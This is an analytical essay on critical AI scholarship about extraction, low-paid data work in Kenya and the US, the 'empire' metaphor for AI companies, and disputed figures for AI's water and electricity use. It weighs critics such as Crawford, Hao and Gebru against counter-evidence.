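# Critical AI scholars on extraction, data workers and concentrated power

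## What the critics argue

Critical AI scholars study artificial intelligence as an industry, asking who supplies the inputs, who earns the money and who makes the decisions. A loose group of academics and journalists in this field all argue that AI depends on human labour, on data that people produced for other purposes, and on minerals, land, water and electricity, and that users of the finished products see little of this. They also argue that the way companies build AI leaves the gains and the control in few hands. They call this extraction, which here means taking labour, data or natural resources on terms that give the taker most of the benefit and leave the source with most of the harm.

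The earliest of the group's best-known books, *Ghost Work* (Gray and Suri, 2019), came out of Microsoft Research. Mary Gray, an anthropologist, and Siddharth Suri, a computer scientist, both worked there and spent five years studying people in the United States and India who do paid tasks online. They coined the term "ghost work" for paid online task work that is hidden from the users of the service it supports. Much of it runs through microtask platforms, websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk that split work into small paid tasks and hand them out through software. Data work is a broader term for human labour that collects, labels, checks or moderates the material used to train and run AI systems. Companies also buy data work from outsourcing firms, such as Sama in Kenya, which employ workers directly to fulfil contracts with technology companies.

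Kate Crawford, a scholar of science and technology studies, co-founded the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, in 2017 and published *Atlas of AI* in 2021. The institute's periodic "landscape" reports cover the power of Big Tech (the largest US technology companies, chiefly Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple) and its control over compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. Karen Hao is a journalist with an engineering degree. According to the Whiting Foundation's *Karen Hao*, she covered AI for *MIT Technology Review* and technology companies for the *Wall Street Journal* before writing *Empire of AI* (2025).

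The computer scientist Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020. Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) recounts that Google fired her for writing a paper on the costs and biases of large language models, while Google called her departure a resignation. In 2021, she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

### Crawford: AI as a material industry

Crawford's argument started with *Anatomy of an AI System*, a 2018 essay and enormous diagram produced with the designer Vladan Joler. It follows an Amazon Echo, a speaker that answers spoken commands, from the mining of its materials to its disposal. *Anatomy of an AI System* calculates that a child digging cobalt in Congo, who might earn a dollar a day, would need more than 700,000 years to earn what Jeff Bezos gained in a day in early 2018, when his fortune was growing by about $275 million a day. The arithmetic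 is right, but it compares a wage with a rise in a share price, and cobalt had rather little to do with Amazon's share price.

Crawford, in *Atlas of AI*, widened the method from one product to the whole industry. The book's central phrase is that AI is a "registry of power". Crawford argues that building AI at scale takes a great deal of capital, so the people who have it choose what to build and what it should optimise. The systems therefore record the existing distribution of power and then strengthen it. Crawford adds that AI is neither artificial, since it consists of rock, fuel and labour, nor intelligent, since it can do nothing without large amounts of human data and rule-making.

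The chapters cover AI's inputs first and then its uses. According to Turning Point's *Mapping the Planetary Costs of AI*, the chapter on earth examines the lithium mine at Silver Peak, Nevada, and compares today's industry with the mining that built San Francisco, which benefited a small minority and left the burdens to everyone else. The labour chapter is largely about Amazon, where automated systems control the work. Crawford traces that kind of supervision back to factory timekeeping and to overseers on slave plantations. In the data chapter, she objects that developers treat any data they can reach as theirs, including police mugshots that a US government agency shared for testing face recognition.

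In her chapter on classification, Crawford discusses Samuel Morton, a nineteenth-century American who ranked human races by measuring skulls. She argues that somebody has to choose the categories into which a system sorts people, and that engineers then present the choice as a technical matter. In the chapter on affect, she applies this argument to software that claims to read emotions from faces. Such software relies on the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory of universal expressions, and Crawford places it in the tradition of physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from the face. She then covers surveillance and the military in a chapter on the state, and connects the book's themes in a conclusion on power. In the epilogue, she sees the same drive to expand in the billionaires' space companies.

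The lithium from Silver Peak goes into phones, cars and laptops, most of which people would buy even without AI, so the earth chapter is better evidence about electronics than about AI. The book came out before ChatGPT, and its classification and affect chapters deal with image classifiers and emotion detectors, the AI of the 2010s. The claim about capital has held up better, because the cost of building a leading model has gone up enormously since 2021.

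Turning Point's reviewer also noticed that Crawford "does not seem eager" to compare AI with colonialism, although the book contains plenty of material for the comparison. She has since become more willing to make it, and has posted online that "AI is in its empire era". With Joler she made *Calculating Empires*, a vast chart of technology and power since 1500, which won a Silver Lion at the Venice Architecture Biennale in 2025.

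### Hao: AI companies as empires

Hao made the comparison with empire the thesis of her book *Empire of AI*, where she writes that after years of reporting she has found "only one metaphor" that captures what the leading AI companies are. European colonial empires seized resources that were not theirs, made the people they subjugated work them, and justified all of it with ideas of their own superiority and modernity. Hao told Tech Policy Press' *Decolonizing the Future* that she counts each company as a separate empire. The book's main case is OpenAI, and each parallel refers to something in that company's history.

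Hao argues that AI companies, like empires, claim other people's resources, mainly data. In Oman Observer's *Karen explores AI’s role in modern imperialism*, she describes people who put their data online without understanding that a company could take it to train models. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, largely on text scraped from the web, along with collections of books. Hao also draws the parallel with empires for labour, where workers earn very little for labelling data and moderating content. OpenAI's best-known case began in 2021, when it hired Kenyan workers through Sama to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that it could train a filter to catch such text.

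Control of research is a less obvious parallel, which Hao explained to Drilled, a climate news outlet. Before ChatGPT, a company that wanted good AI researchers had to promise that they could publish their work. OpenAI spread the idea that publishing openly might help "bad actors", and other companies found that they too could restrict publication and still keep their staff. In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model for this reason. Since most AI researchers already worked for Big Tech, the companies' view of what the public should know came to shape the whole discipline. "It's not actually a science anymore," Hao says. "It's just PR." That goes too far even by her own account, because in the same interview she praises researchers who use open models to estimate the energy use of closed ones.

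Hao also compares OpenAI's stated purpose, to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, to an empire's civilising mission. AGI roughly means a system that matches the whole range of human intelligence. Hao objects that nobody agrees on what that range is, which lets executives fit the term to the audience. She told Drilled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presents AGI to Congress as something that will cure cancer and solve climate change. She said it is presented to other chief executives as a substitute for hiring employees, and to consumers as a friend. Empires also claimed that they were morally better than rival empires and so had to outcompete them. OpenAI's founders said something similar in 2015, when they wanted someone other than Google to reach AGI first.

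A review by the Center for Digital Action calls the reconstruction of OpenAI's history the most persuasive part of Hao's book. Her reporting also contributes most there, because she can point to particular decisions and the people who made them. The parallels on data and labour need different evidence, about what the sources gave up and got in return.

Hao's empire language rests partly on a more technical complaint about scale. She argues that companies had no scientific need to pour ever more data and computing power into ever larger models. She says research was heading towards smaller models before ChatGPT, and that the AI systems that help with weather prediction or electricity grids are task-specific, cheap to run and trained on curated data. She judges the benefits of the large models "very unclear". That judgement is harder to defend now, because large general-purpose models have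 become far more capable since her book appeared. But the charge of extraction depends on whether the people who bear the burdens share in the benefits, and the models' greater capability doesn't show that they do.

### Is "empire" the right word?

Hao compares AI companies to colonial empires because of what they take, whom they put to work and how they justify it. An obvious objection is that empires ruled by force, while AI companies mostly sign contracts and sell subscriptions, which Kenyan data workers and ChatGPT users can walk away from. Hao concedes in her book's prologue that the companies do not practise the overt violence of the old empires.

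Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, communication scholars who have written about "data colonialism" for almost a decade, defend the comparison in a similar way. In *AI's Colonial Reckoning* (2026), they reduce colonialism to two principles, neither of which includes military force: a drive to seize assets across the world for the benefit of extractive elites, and a mindset that justifies the seizure. Pope Leo XIV also used the word "colonialism" for the power of the AI industry in an encyclical in May 2026.

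They were replying to the historian Quinn Slobodian, whose essay *Digital Bandung*, in The Ideas Letter, is the most careful attack on the comparison. Slobodian says empires were mostly a form of statecraft. Chartered companies did conquer territory in the early period, but by the late nineteenth century imperialism was largely a state project. Today governments block digital services and coerce the companies that provide them, so in his view "empire" adds little to the older topic of transnational corporate power. Slobodian also thinks the word misleads about who benefits. More than half of Americans have a stake in Big Tech through shares, pensions or retirement accounts, and users get pleasure and convenience from the products. He would call such people "digital creoles", part exploited and part beneficiary, rather than natives under occupation.

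Slobodian writes that empires rarely ruled by smothering force, but delegated, traded and worked through local middlemen, the compradors. This point helps Hao's argument more than it hurts it. If he is right, a contract with an outsourcing firm in Nairobi looks more like historical empire than the objection about force suggests. His point about pensions fits an American office worker with a retirement account, but he restricts it to the Global North, which leaves out most of the people in Hao's reporting.

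Slobodian's argument about political authority is stronger. Hao often says that "when people rise, empires fall", and her favourite example is Cerrillos, on the edge of Santiago, where residents campaigned against a Google data centre that would have drawn on the public water supply (she has since corrected the book's figure for its water use). They stalled the project for five years, and Chile's government set up a round table where residents and companies discuss data centre plans. Slobodian calls the slogan misleading because empires fell for many reasons and nation-states usually replaced them. The Chilean case tends to support him, since the residents won by getting their own government to act, and a colony has no government of its own.

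Couldry and Mejias grant that capitalism still orders the world and say they are tracing how colonialism led to its present stage. The media scholar Orit Halpern takes a middle position in *Uneven development*, accepting that colonial history shapes today's data systems but asking scholars to trace particular colonies and archives instead of likening platforms to empires in general. The idea is also more than an academic fashion, because digital rights activists in the Global South had been developing and popularising it for a decade, as Nothias (2025) shows in *An intellectual history of digital colonialism*.

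The comparison with empires describes reasonably well who takes what and with what excuse, but it does not accurately describe who governs. The charge of extraction doesn't depend on the comparison, since wages, water use and market shares are the same whether or not OpenAI is an empire. A weakness in the definition of extraction is that it omits consent, so a deal that both sides freely accept can still count as extractive if one side keeps most of the gain. The critics want to include such deals because poor people often consent to bad terms. But an unequal split does not by itself show that the deal left anyone worse off.

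### Doom as a sales pitch

Much of what Gebru has said publicly in 2026 concerns the belief that AI might wipe out humanity. Her fullest statement is her interview with Duran, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026). The people who fund and build AI both promise utopia and warn of apocalypse, which Gebru interprets as a coded claim that letting them control AI will bring utopia and stopping them will bring apocalypse. She links the current amount of such talk to defence contracts and to the planned stock market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), broadcast after she won a Right Livelihood Award, Gebru says the companies are lobbying to regulate themselves and to escape liability under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it.

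Hao sees the same people differently. She told Drilled that she used to think executives' public rhetoric differed from their real beliefs, but her reporting changed her mind. Employees who had once been indifferent to AGI and stayed for the salary had become complete believers. Hao seems closer to the truth on this. Gebru herself says Elon Musk told her in 2015 that AI could kill every human being, years before there were any listings to promote. A sincere belief can still be convenient, and neither its sincerity nor its convenience settles whether the danger is real.

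Gebru's memoir and manifesto, *Deep Unlearning*, comes out in the United States in February 2027.

### What they would do about it

The critics disagree about remedies. Gray and Suri expect on-demand work to grow and want to make it decent. They propose changes to the platforms, such as letting workers carry their ratings from one site to another, and to the safety net, such as health cover and paid leave that do not depend on a single employer. Both Rochelle LaPlante, a campaigner for digital workers' rights, and James Manyika, then a senior partner at the consultancy McKinsey, praised their book, which suggests that the proposals are moderate.

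The AI Now Institute's reports trace AI companies' dominance to advantages in data, compute and geopolitical standing. Better terms for workers would leave those advantages in place, so the institute calls for structural limits: antitrust action, firm legal bans on some uses of data, and rules that make companies prove their products are safe before release instead of leaving the public to prove harm afterwards.

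DAIR emphasises who asks the research questions. In its Data Workers' Inquiry, data workers research their own workplaces and publish what they find, partly to help them organise. Gebru wants the same independence for the whole field. She told Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, that funding should change first and should stop coming from corporations and the military. Yet her allies Gray, Suri and Crawford have all done their research while on Microsoft's payroll. Gebru's model for the field is Te Hiku Media, a small organisation in New Zealand that builds tools for reviving the Māori language.

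Hao admires Te Hiku too, and lately she has focused on resistance. She co-created the AI Resist List, which collects grassroots campaigns against the industry. In August 2026 she told Mahale, in *Karen Hao on how the imperial myth of AI’s inevitability*, that "the only way to develop decolonial AI systems is to be local".

Most of these remedies could coexist, but Hao's conflicts with Gray and Suri's. If companies replaced large models with small ones trained on curated data, as Hao wants, they would need far fewer people to label data and moderate content, and many of the jobs that Gray and Suri hope to improve would disappear.

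## Is data work exploitation or opportunity?

Whether anyone should regret the loss of those jobs depends on how good they are, and the best-known findings seem to contradict each other. Economists found that young people in Nairobi who got a referral to Sama later earned over a third more than similar people without one. A journalist found that some of Sama's workers there took home $2 an hour or less for reading descriptions of child abuse. Both findings hold up, so much of the disagreement is about what to compare the jobs with.

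### Automation's last mile

The research for *Ghost Work* began in 2013 and ended well before ChatGPT's release, so the book's pay figures and many of its tasks are out of date. Gray, Suri and their team interviewed more than 200 people, collected tens of thousands of survey responses and ran dozens of behavioural experiments. They studied four different platforms. Amazon's Mechanical Turk set the norms for the industry, and Microsoft's Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS) is typical of large technology companies' internal platforms. LeadGenius is a start-up with social aims that helps businesses find customers, and Amara is a non-profit site where people caption and translate videos. Gray and Suri included the last two partly to show that companies can choose to design better conditions.

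The book's central idea is the "paradox of automation's last mile". Engineers automate a task as far as they can, but the software still fails on some cases, so the company pays people to handle them. For example, when an Uber driver shaves off his beard and the software no longer recognises his face, a woman in Hyderabad has a few seconds to compare two photographs and decide whether he can keep driving. Answers like hers become training data, the software learns to handle such cases, and that work disappears. By then people want software to do something more ambitious, which it does badly, so companies need human judgement again. Gray and Suri conclude that the desire to eliminate human labour always generates new tasks for humans. Their argument doesn't establish how many tasks there will be, what they will pay or who will get them.

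Joan, one of the workers in Gray and Suri's book, lives in Houston with her 81-year-old mother and labels pictures that social media users have flagged as offensive. After years of practice, she can earn about $40 in a ten-hour day, or $4 an hour. The federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, but it does not cover independent contractors. Gray and Suri write that experienced workers can earn about as much as they would in an ordinary service job, which is hard to reconcile with Joan's earnings. Her choice makes more sense given her mother's situation, since somebody else would have to be at home if Joan took a job in a shop.

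Workers also spend a lot of unpaid time looking for tasks, and software can reject their work or close their accounts with no appeal. Gray and Suri want a new legal category of employment to deal with some of these problems. The law professor Matt Bodie, who admired the book, complained in Jotwell that they were vague about what the category would be.

### Workers as researchers

DAIR's Data Workers' Inquiry takes its name from a list of 100 questions that Karl Marx addressed to French workers in 1880 because he believed only they could fully describe their conditions. Miceli, Dinika and colleagues describe the project in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research*. Between 2023 and 2025, it took on 25 data workers from ten countries, including Kenya, Syria, Venezuela and Germany, for 50 to 70 hours each. It paid them €35 an hour, about what an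 entry-level researcher earns at a German university. The organisers trained them in research methods and gave each inquiry a budget and an adviser. The workers chose their own questions, interviewed or surveyed their colleagues, and produced 21 works, including comics, podcasts, documentaries and written reports.

The harms they describe include wage theft, insecurity, the exploitation of migrants, psychological damage and sexual violence. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, Alexis Chávez writes about Mechanical Turk workers in Latin America whom Amazon pays in gift cards. Two workers in France draw a comic about impersonating chatbots for Scale AI, a large data work company. Botlhokwa Ranta, who moderated Facebook content at Sama, made a magazine about migrant women there whose visas depended on their jobs. While working on it, she learned that dismissed migrant workers were stranded in Nairobi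 with debts and expiring visas. She and the organisers helped set up a fund that got 11 women home.

The project recruited only data workers who were already involved in organising. Miceli and colleagues have a good reason for this, because such people understand the risks of speaking out and have contacts who can help. People who organise usually have grievances, though, so the project can show what happens in data work but not how often. This matters less for harms that come from company policy, such as payment in gift cards, because one reliable witness can establish the policy for everyone it covers. It matters more for psychological damage, which varies from person to person, so the accounts of 25 activists cannot show how common it is.

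### What the work pays

The figures that critics quote most come from *TIME*. For *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) examined hundreds of pages of documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the roughly three dozen Sama employees who labelled text for OpenAI from November 2021. The employees took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax, though Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover premises, benefits and supervisors. All four workers said the material had scarred them mentally, and they described the counselling as rare and unhelpful. Sama disputed their account of the counselling.

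That project ended in March 2022, so its wage figures are also dated. Pay in Kenya may not have improved much since then. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes a workforce that often earns just a few dollars a day, though this is a reporter's impression rather than a survey finding.

A group of US legislators cited an estimated median of $1.77 an hour on the microtask platform Mechanical Turk, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Gray and Suri's research suggests that figures like this need caution. On the platforms they studied, a small group of regulars did most of the work, while many others tried a few tasks and left. A median that counts every worker equally therefore reflects the pay of beginners more than that of people who live off the work.

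The most recent pay survey is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. They surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Only 23% had health insurance through their employer, and a quarter relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% of respondents were paid for that time. A median worker who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns less than $12 an hour once that time is counted.

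TechEquity and AWU-CWA found respondents through social media and worker networks. In the invitation, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, they told people that the results would support organisations "working to build worker power", so unhappy workers had more reason to reply. They conclude that US data workers face similar conditions to those in the Global South. That may be true of insecurity, but $15 an hour is over seven times what Sama's labellers took home.

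### The Nairobi trial

Defenders of data work compare it with the workers' alternatives. In Kenya, informal jobs made up 83.6% of employment in 2018, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, and a salaried job with health care and a pension is hard to find.

The best evidence for this side is a randomised trial. In *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021) worked with Sama and 1,115 applicants to its training programme, who were mostly poor and in their twenties. They randomly assigned 281 applicants to a control group that got nothing, 286 to a ten-day course in digital skills, and 548 to the course plus a referral for a job at Sama. The referral did not guarantee a job, and only about half of those referred ever worked there. Interviewers phoned the participants about 16 months after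 the start and again after about two and a half years.

By the second call, the referral group was earning 37% more than the control group, and its unemployment rate was ten percentage points below the control group's 30%. Women gained more than men (60% against 26%). The referral group also had more savings and rated their lives half a step higher on a ten-step scale. These averages include referred people who never worked at Sama, so the gain for those who did was about twice as large. The course alone brought no significant gain, which means the benefit came from the job.

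The referral group earned 37% more than the control group but also worked 22% more hours. This implies that average hourly earnings were only about 12% higher, so most of the gain came from having more work. The extra work was still a real benefit, since nearly a third of the control group had no job. But the gain is better evidence of how scarce jobs were in Nairobi than of how well Sama paid.

The trial has limits as evidence about data work in general. Sama was a partner in it, and the jobs that Atkin and colleagues describe involve tagging images and classifying data for clients such as Google and Walmart. The researchers did not test how reading about rape and murder all week affects workers.

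Many workers defend these jobs. When Sama dropped the OpenAI project, managers told the labellers that the company no longer wanted to expose them to the content they were labelling. One labeller told Perrigo that the workers had replied that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families". Sama moved most of them to lower-paid work and let others go.

Online work also provides opportunities for people whom ordinary employers exclude. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *‘Ghost Work’ in Modi’s India* highlights Gray and Suri's interviews with Indian Muslims facing discrimination, and with women who would attract gossip for working call-centre night shifts. On the four platforms in *Ghost Work*, between 29% and 54% of workers gave something other than money as their main motive, such as learning skills or being their own boss. In the US survey, 34% of respondents had a disability, and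 many respondents wanted to keep their jobs if the pay and conditions improved.

I would not read all of this as satisfaction with the work, and defenders of data work shouldn't either, because flexibility matters most to people who cannot get childcare, safe transport or a fair hearing from an employer.

### Compared with what?

Atkin and colleagues call Sama's pay generous. It averaged $301 a month including benefits, which they put at 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage. Employees typically worked 22 nine-hour shifts a month, so this comes to $1.52 an hour. Perrigo, trying to show how little Sama's workers earned, cites the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi, which was also $1.52 an hour. Both comparisons are legitimate because Kenya has no universal minimum wage, and whether the pay looks generous depends on which minimum is used.

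A living wage is a higher standard. Gray and Suri cite a 2018 calculation that a full-time worker in Alabama, one of the cheapest states, needed $14.65 an hour to rent a two-bedroom home. The median worker in the 2025 survey earns slightly more than that per hour but has only 29 paid hours a week, so their weekly income is about a quarter less than they would need, even at 2018 rents.

Critics often prefer to compare pay with the value the work creates. Sama's labellers took home between 11% and 16% of what OpenAI paid for their time, but that only measures the split between them and Sama. OpenAI said its contracts with Sama were worth about $150,000 in total, and by the time Perrigo's story came out, OpenAI was discussing a valuation of $29 billion. But nobody knows how much of that valuation came from a filter for toxic text. The labellers were easy to replace, which probably explains their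 pay better than the filter's value does.

The trial can't refute the charge of extraction, because workers can gain from a job while their employer's client gains far more. It does refute the stronger claim that data work generally leaves people worse off. Ordinary labelling jobs seem worth having if they are better than the local alternatives, though the client's larger share of the benefit is a reason to pay workers more. Graphic content is different because workers can't easily judge in advance how months of it will affect them, and a wage comparison leaves out that harm.

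### Unions, courts and the end of Sama

Kenyan data workers have tried to get better terms. Some of them, including workers at Sama, formed the African Content Moderators Union in 2023. The union is the subject of Mathenge's documentary in *Data Workers Organizing*. The Data Labelers Association campaigns for higher pay, mental health care and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, told Koebler that he used to annotate pornography for eight hours a day and then start a second job as the human behind AI sex chatbots. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder, and eventually quit.

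About 185 former Facebook moderators have also taken Meta and Sama to court, seeking $1.6 billion over allegations that include human trafficking, unfair dismissal and union busting. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it, but lost its appeal in September 2024, as ABC News reported in *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. The decision suggests that workers hired through an outsourcing firm can still sue the firm's foreign client in Kenya. In February 2026 the labour court postponed rulings that the moderators had been waiting for, according to allAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026). Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* that pressure on Meta over the moderators' mental health continued into November.

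The workers can't count on their government. In *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, Gathimba (2026) argues that Kenya's leaders are so keen on outsourcing jobs that they have effectively sided with Meta in a separate case about posts during the Tigray war.

Sama itself is closing. In April 2026 it announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). In November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that the company was selling its assets and had cited lawsuits as the reason. A defender of data work could say that the lawsuits destroyed the jobs that had raised incomes in the trial. Sama's explanation deserves some doubt, though, since losing a client that supported over a thousand jobs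 would endanger most companies of its kind. The episode also shows that even a good outsourcing job offers little protection when one distant client can end it.

### Has the last mile moved?

AI companies increasingly want harder judgements than Joan's, so they pay doctors, lawyers and programmers far more than ordinary labellers to write and grade difficult answers. As Gray and Suri's mechanism predicts, once models learned the easy judgements, companies became more ambitious and needed people for harder ones. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who has interviewed click workers from 30 countries, told AFP (2025) that generative AI will need human-verified data for as long as it relies on automated learning.

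The new tasks mostly go to different people, though. Gray and Suri write that once workers have trained a system, they "move on to the next tasks", but someone who sorts pictures in Houston or Nairobi cannot move on to grading legal briefs. So demand for human judgement can continue while most of the people who used to supply it lose their income.

Robotics fits the mechanism less well. Developers want recordings of physical skill, and some factory workers now wear head-mounted cameras while they do their usual jobs. The cameras produce training data without creating any new tasks. These workers' position is closer to that of writers whose text was used to train language models, except that the factory workers may be helping to build their own direct replacements. In the US survey of data workers, 36% of respondents also believed they were training AI to take their jobs.

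Gray and Suri also underestimated how much machines could learn without people. They treated the board game go as a special case because its rules are fixed and a computer can tell who won, whereas they thought most real work needed human discernment. They suggested that the champion program AlphaGo Zero built on human games, but it learned by playing against itself. Computers can often check answers in programming and mathematics too, and models now improve at both with much less human grading.

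The mechanism still explains why human work keeps appearing in tasks just beyond AI's abilities, but it is much weaker as a forecast of employment. Gray and Suri estimated that 60% of today's global employment would probably become some form of ghost work by 2055. For that to happen, new tasks would have to appear faster than machines learn to do them, and their study measured neither rate.

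## How much water, energy and data does AI take, and from whom?

The critics argue that, as with labour, particular people and places bear the burden of supplying AI's water, electricity and data while the benefits go elsewhere. Disputes often confuse AI's total use with what one project takes from one place. An amount of water that is trivial for a country can be serious for a town, so both sides can quote correct figures without addressing each other's point, although the best-known dispute began with an incorrect figure.

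### The Cerrillos error

In 2019, nine years into Chile's drought, Google sought approval for its data centre in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people where residents later stalled the project. Google wrote in its filing that cooling the servers could take 169 litres of drinking water a second. Hao wrote in *Empire of AI* that this could be more than a thousand times what all the residents used. She had converted Google's figure to a yearly total and divided it by 5,097,946 litres, the local water utility's figure for household use in 2019.

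Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, noticed that this figure implied each resident used less than a fifth of a litre a day, too little to stay alive. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (2025), he guessed that someone had confused litres with cubic metres, which hold 1,000 litres each. Hao had wondered about the figure before publication. Her Chilean collaborator asked the utility about it and got no reply, so they relied on local journalists and organisations who vouched for it. They investigated again after Masley's challenge, and in December Hao (2025) confirmed that the utility's document had labelled cubic metres as litres.

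At 169 litres a second, the data centre would use 5.33 billion litres a year. Residents used 5.10 billion litres in 2019, so the correct ratio is 1.045. Hao's book now says the data centre could use more water than the whole population of Cerrillos.

Masley's own ratio is about 0.22, because he estimates expected use while Hao uses the permitted maximum. Companies request enough water to cover the hottest days with every server running. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, had a similar maximum and used about 20% of it. From this, Masley expects the Cerrillos data centre to have needed about 3.8 million litres a day, which he puts at 3% of the supply of a water system serving 650,000 people. That is the share of 19,500 people, or 0.22 of the population of Cerrillos. Correcting a mistake he made in converting days to years lowers the ratio to 0.19. His claim that Hao was wrong by a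 factor of 4,500 therefore combines a real error of a factor of 1,000 with a disagreement about whether to count expected or maximum use.

Hao gives two reasons for using the maximum. Researchers have not agreed on how much to lower that figure for an unbuilt data centre, and companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, asked for 48% more water at three existing data centres in Aragon, Spain, citing hotter weather.

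Masley's figure is probably closer to an ordinary year. The Google data centre that used the most water in 2024, in Iowa, consumed about 2.7 million gallons a day, according to an article by Molly Taft that Undark republished from *Wired*. That is 3.7 billion litres a year, well below the Cerrillos maximum. According to Semafor's *Chile Google data center gets permit partially revoked*, Google planned to use 7.6 million litres a day in Cerrillos, about half the maximum. But Google's plan for Uruguay had the same figure, which also became public after a court fight, so Semafor may have confused the two projects.

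Climate Case Chart's *Municipality of Cerrillos (Google Data Center) v. Evaluation Commission* describes how, in 2020, the municipality and 14 residents challenged the approval of a Google data center. In February 2022 Google proposed cooling the servers with air, which removed the need for its three wells. The municipality and 13 of the residents then dropped their claims, but one resident continued. In 2024 the environmental court ordered officials to reassess the project because they had not ruled out serious harm to the aquifer, and it wanted them to consider climate change under the most adverse conditions. Google paused its permit, as CBS News reported, and later halted the project without having drawn any water from the aquifer.

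The ruling supports Hao's choice of the maximum, at least for deciding whether to approve a data centre during a drought. Her original figure was still harmful, because anyone who believed it would have thought one data centre could use as much water as 88 million people.

### Withdrawal and consumption

Hao's second correction concerns AI's water use worldwide. Her book said that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027, half as much as the United Kingdom does. The estimate comes from *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang, Islam and colleagues, 2023), but it is for water withdrawal, which is all water taken from a source, while consumption is the part not returned. The paper projected withdrawal of 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres and consumption of 0.38 to 0.60 billion, about a tenth as much.

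Most of the difference comes from power stations, which take in water for cooling and return most of it. Hao has changed "consume" to "use" and now says the total includes water for generating electricity. Masley had also complained that her paragraph made all the water sound like drinking water. By his reading of the study, drinking water would be about 3% of the total.

The distinction between withdrawal and consumption matters because consumption is what makes water scarce locally, as *Position* (2026), a paper on open-source AI, points out. Even the withdrawal figure is small on a world scale. People withdraw roughly 4,000 billion cubic metres of fresh water a year, so AI's share in 2027 would be between 0.1% and 0.2%.

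Estimates for a single query vary even more. *Expert Assessment* (2025) compares Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres for a typical Gemini text prompt with the French company Mistral's 45 millilitres for a query to its assistant. Google counts only cooling water at the data centre, while Mistral includes the water used to generate electricity. Jonathan Koomey, a computing researcher, told Taft that he increasingly thinks this off-site water should be left out, since hardly anyone counts it for other industries. Either method can be fair if it is also applied to the industry that AI is being compared with.

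### Small shares in dry places

In Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, data centres were expected to use 905 million gallons of water in 2025. Masley calculates that this is 0.12% of the county's water use, compared with 3.8% for golf courses, and that data centres bring in 50 times as much tax revenue per gallon as golf courses. This revenue counts against the charge of extraction because it stays in the place that supplies the water, but data centres provide few permanent jobs.

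Hao gives the example of Iowa, where Microsoft's data centres used 11.5 million gallons of water in one month of GPT-4's training, or 6% of the local district's water. Masley replies that 14 acres of corn need the same amount. Both are right, but Iowa's corn grows almost entirely on rain, so a few more acres would not strain the district's pipes and wells as a data centre does.

Masley says he has found nowhere in America where a data centre's normal operation has harmed access to water. This seriously challenges the critics, who have had every reason to look for such a place. A data centre can still use a large share of the local supply, however. Masley uses The Dalles, a small town, as his example of a site that stays far below its permit, but *The Oregonian* reported in 2022 that Google was using over a quarter of the town's water. The newspaper got the figures only after a legal battle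 with the city, which had called them a trade secret.

Uruguay's environment ministry also withheld Google's figures as proprietary. Daniel Pena, a sociology researcher, sued and won in March 2023, and the ministry revealed that Google planned to take two million gallons of drinking water a day, enough for 55,000 people. Soon afterwards, a drought left much of Montevideo with salty tap water, and thousands protested. Masley suspects that the data centre would normally have used about 0.3% of the city's supply, and even the full two million gallons would have been 1.5%. Google switched to waterless cooling and cut the project to a third of its size. The secrecy is harder to defend than the volume, because residents cannot judge a project without knowing how much water it would use.

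Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell, told Taft that water for data centres is not a nationwide crisis in the United States but will be "a big problem" in places that are already short of it. That seems the fairest summary of the evidence. Neither national averages nor a story about one dry town is enough to show where those places are and how common they are.

### Electricity

Air cooling saves water but usually uses more electricity, so it shifts some of the demand from aquifers to the grid. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, puts data centres' electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. Worldwide electricity consumption that year was 28,600 terawatt-hours, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centres of every kind used about 1.7% of the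 total.

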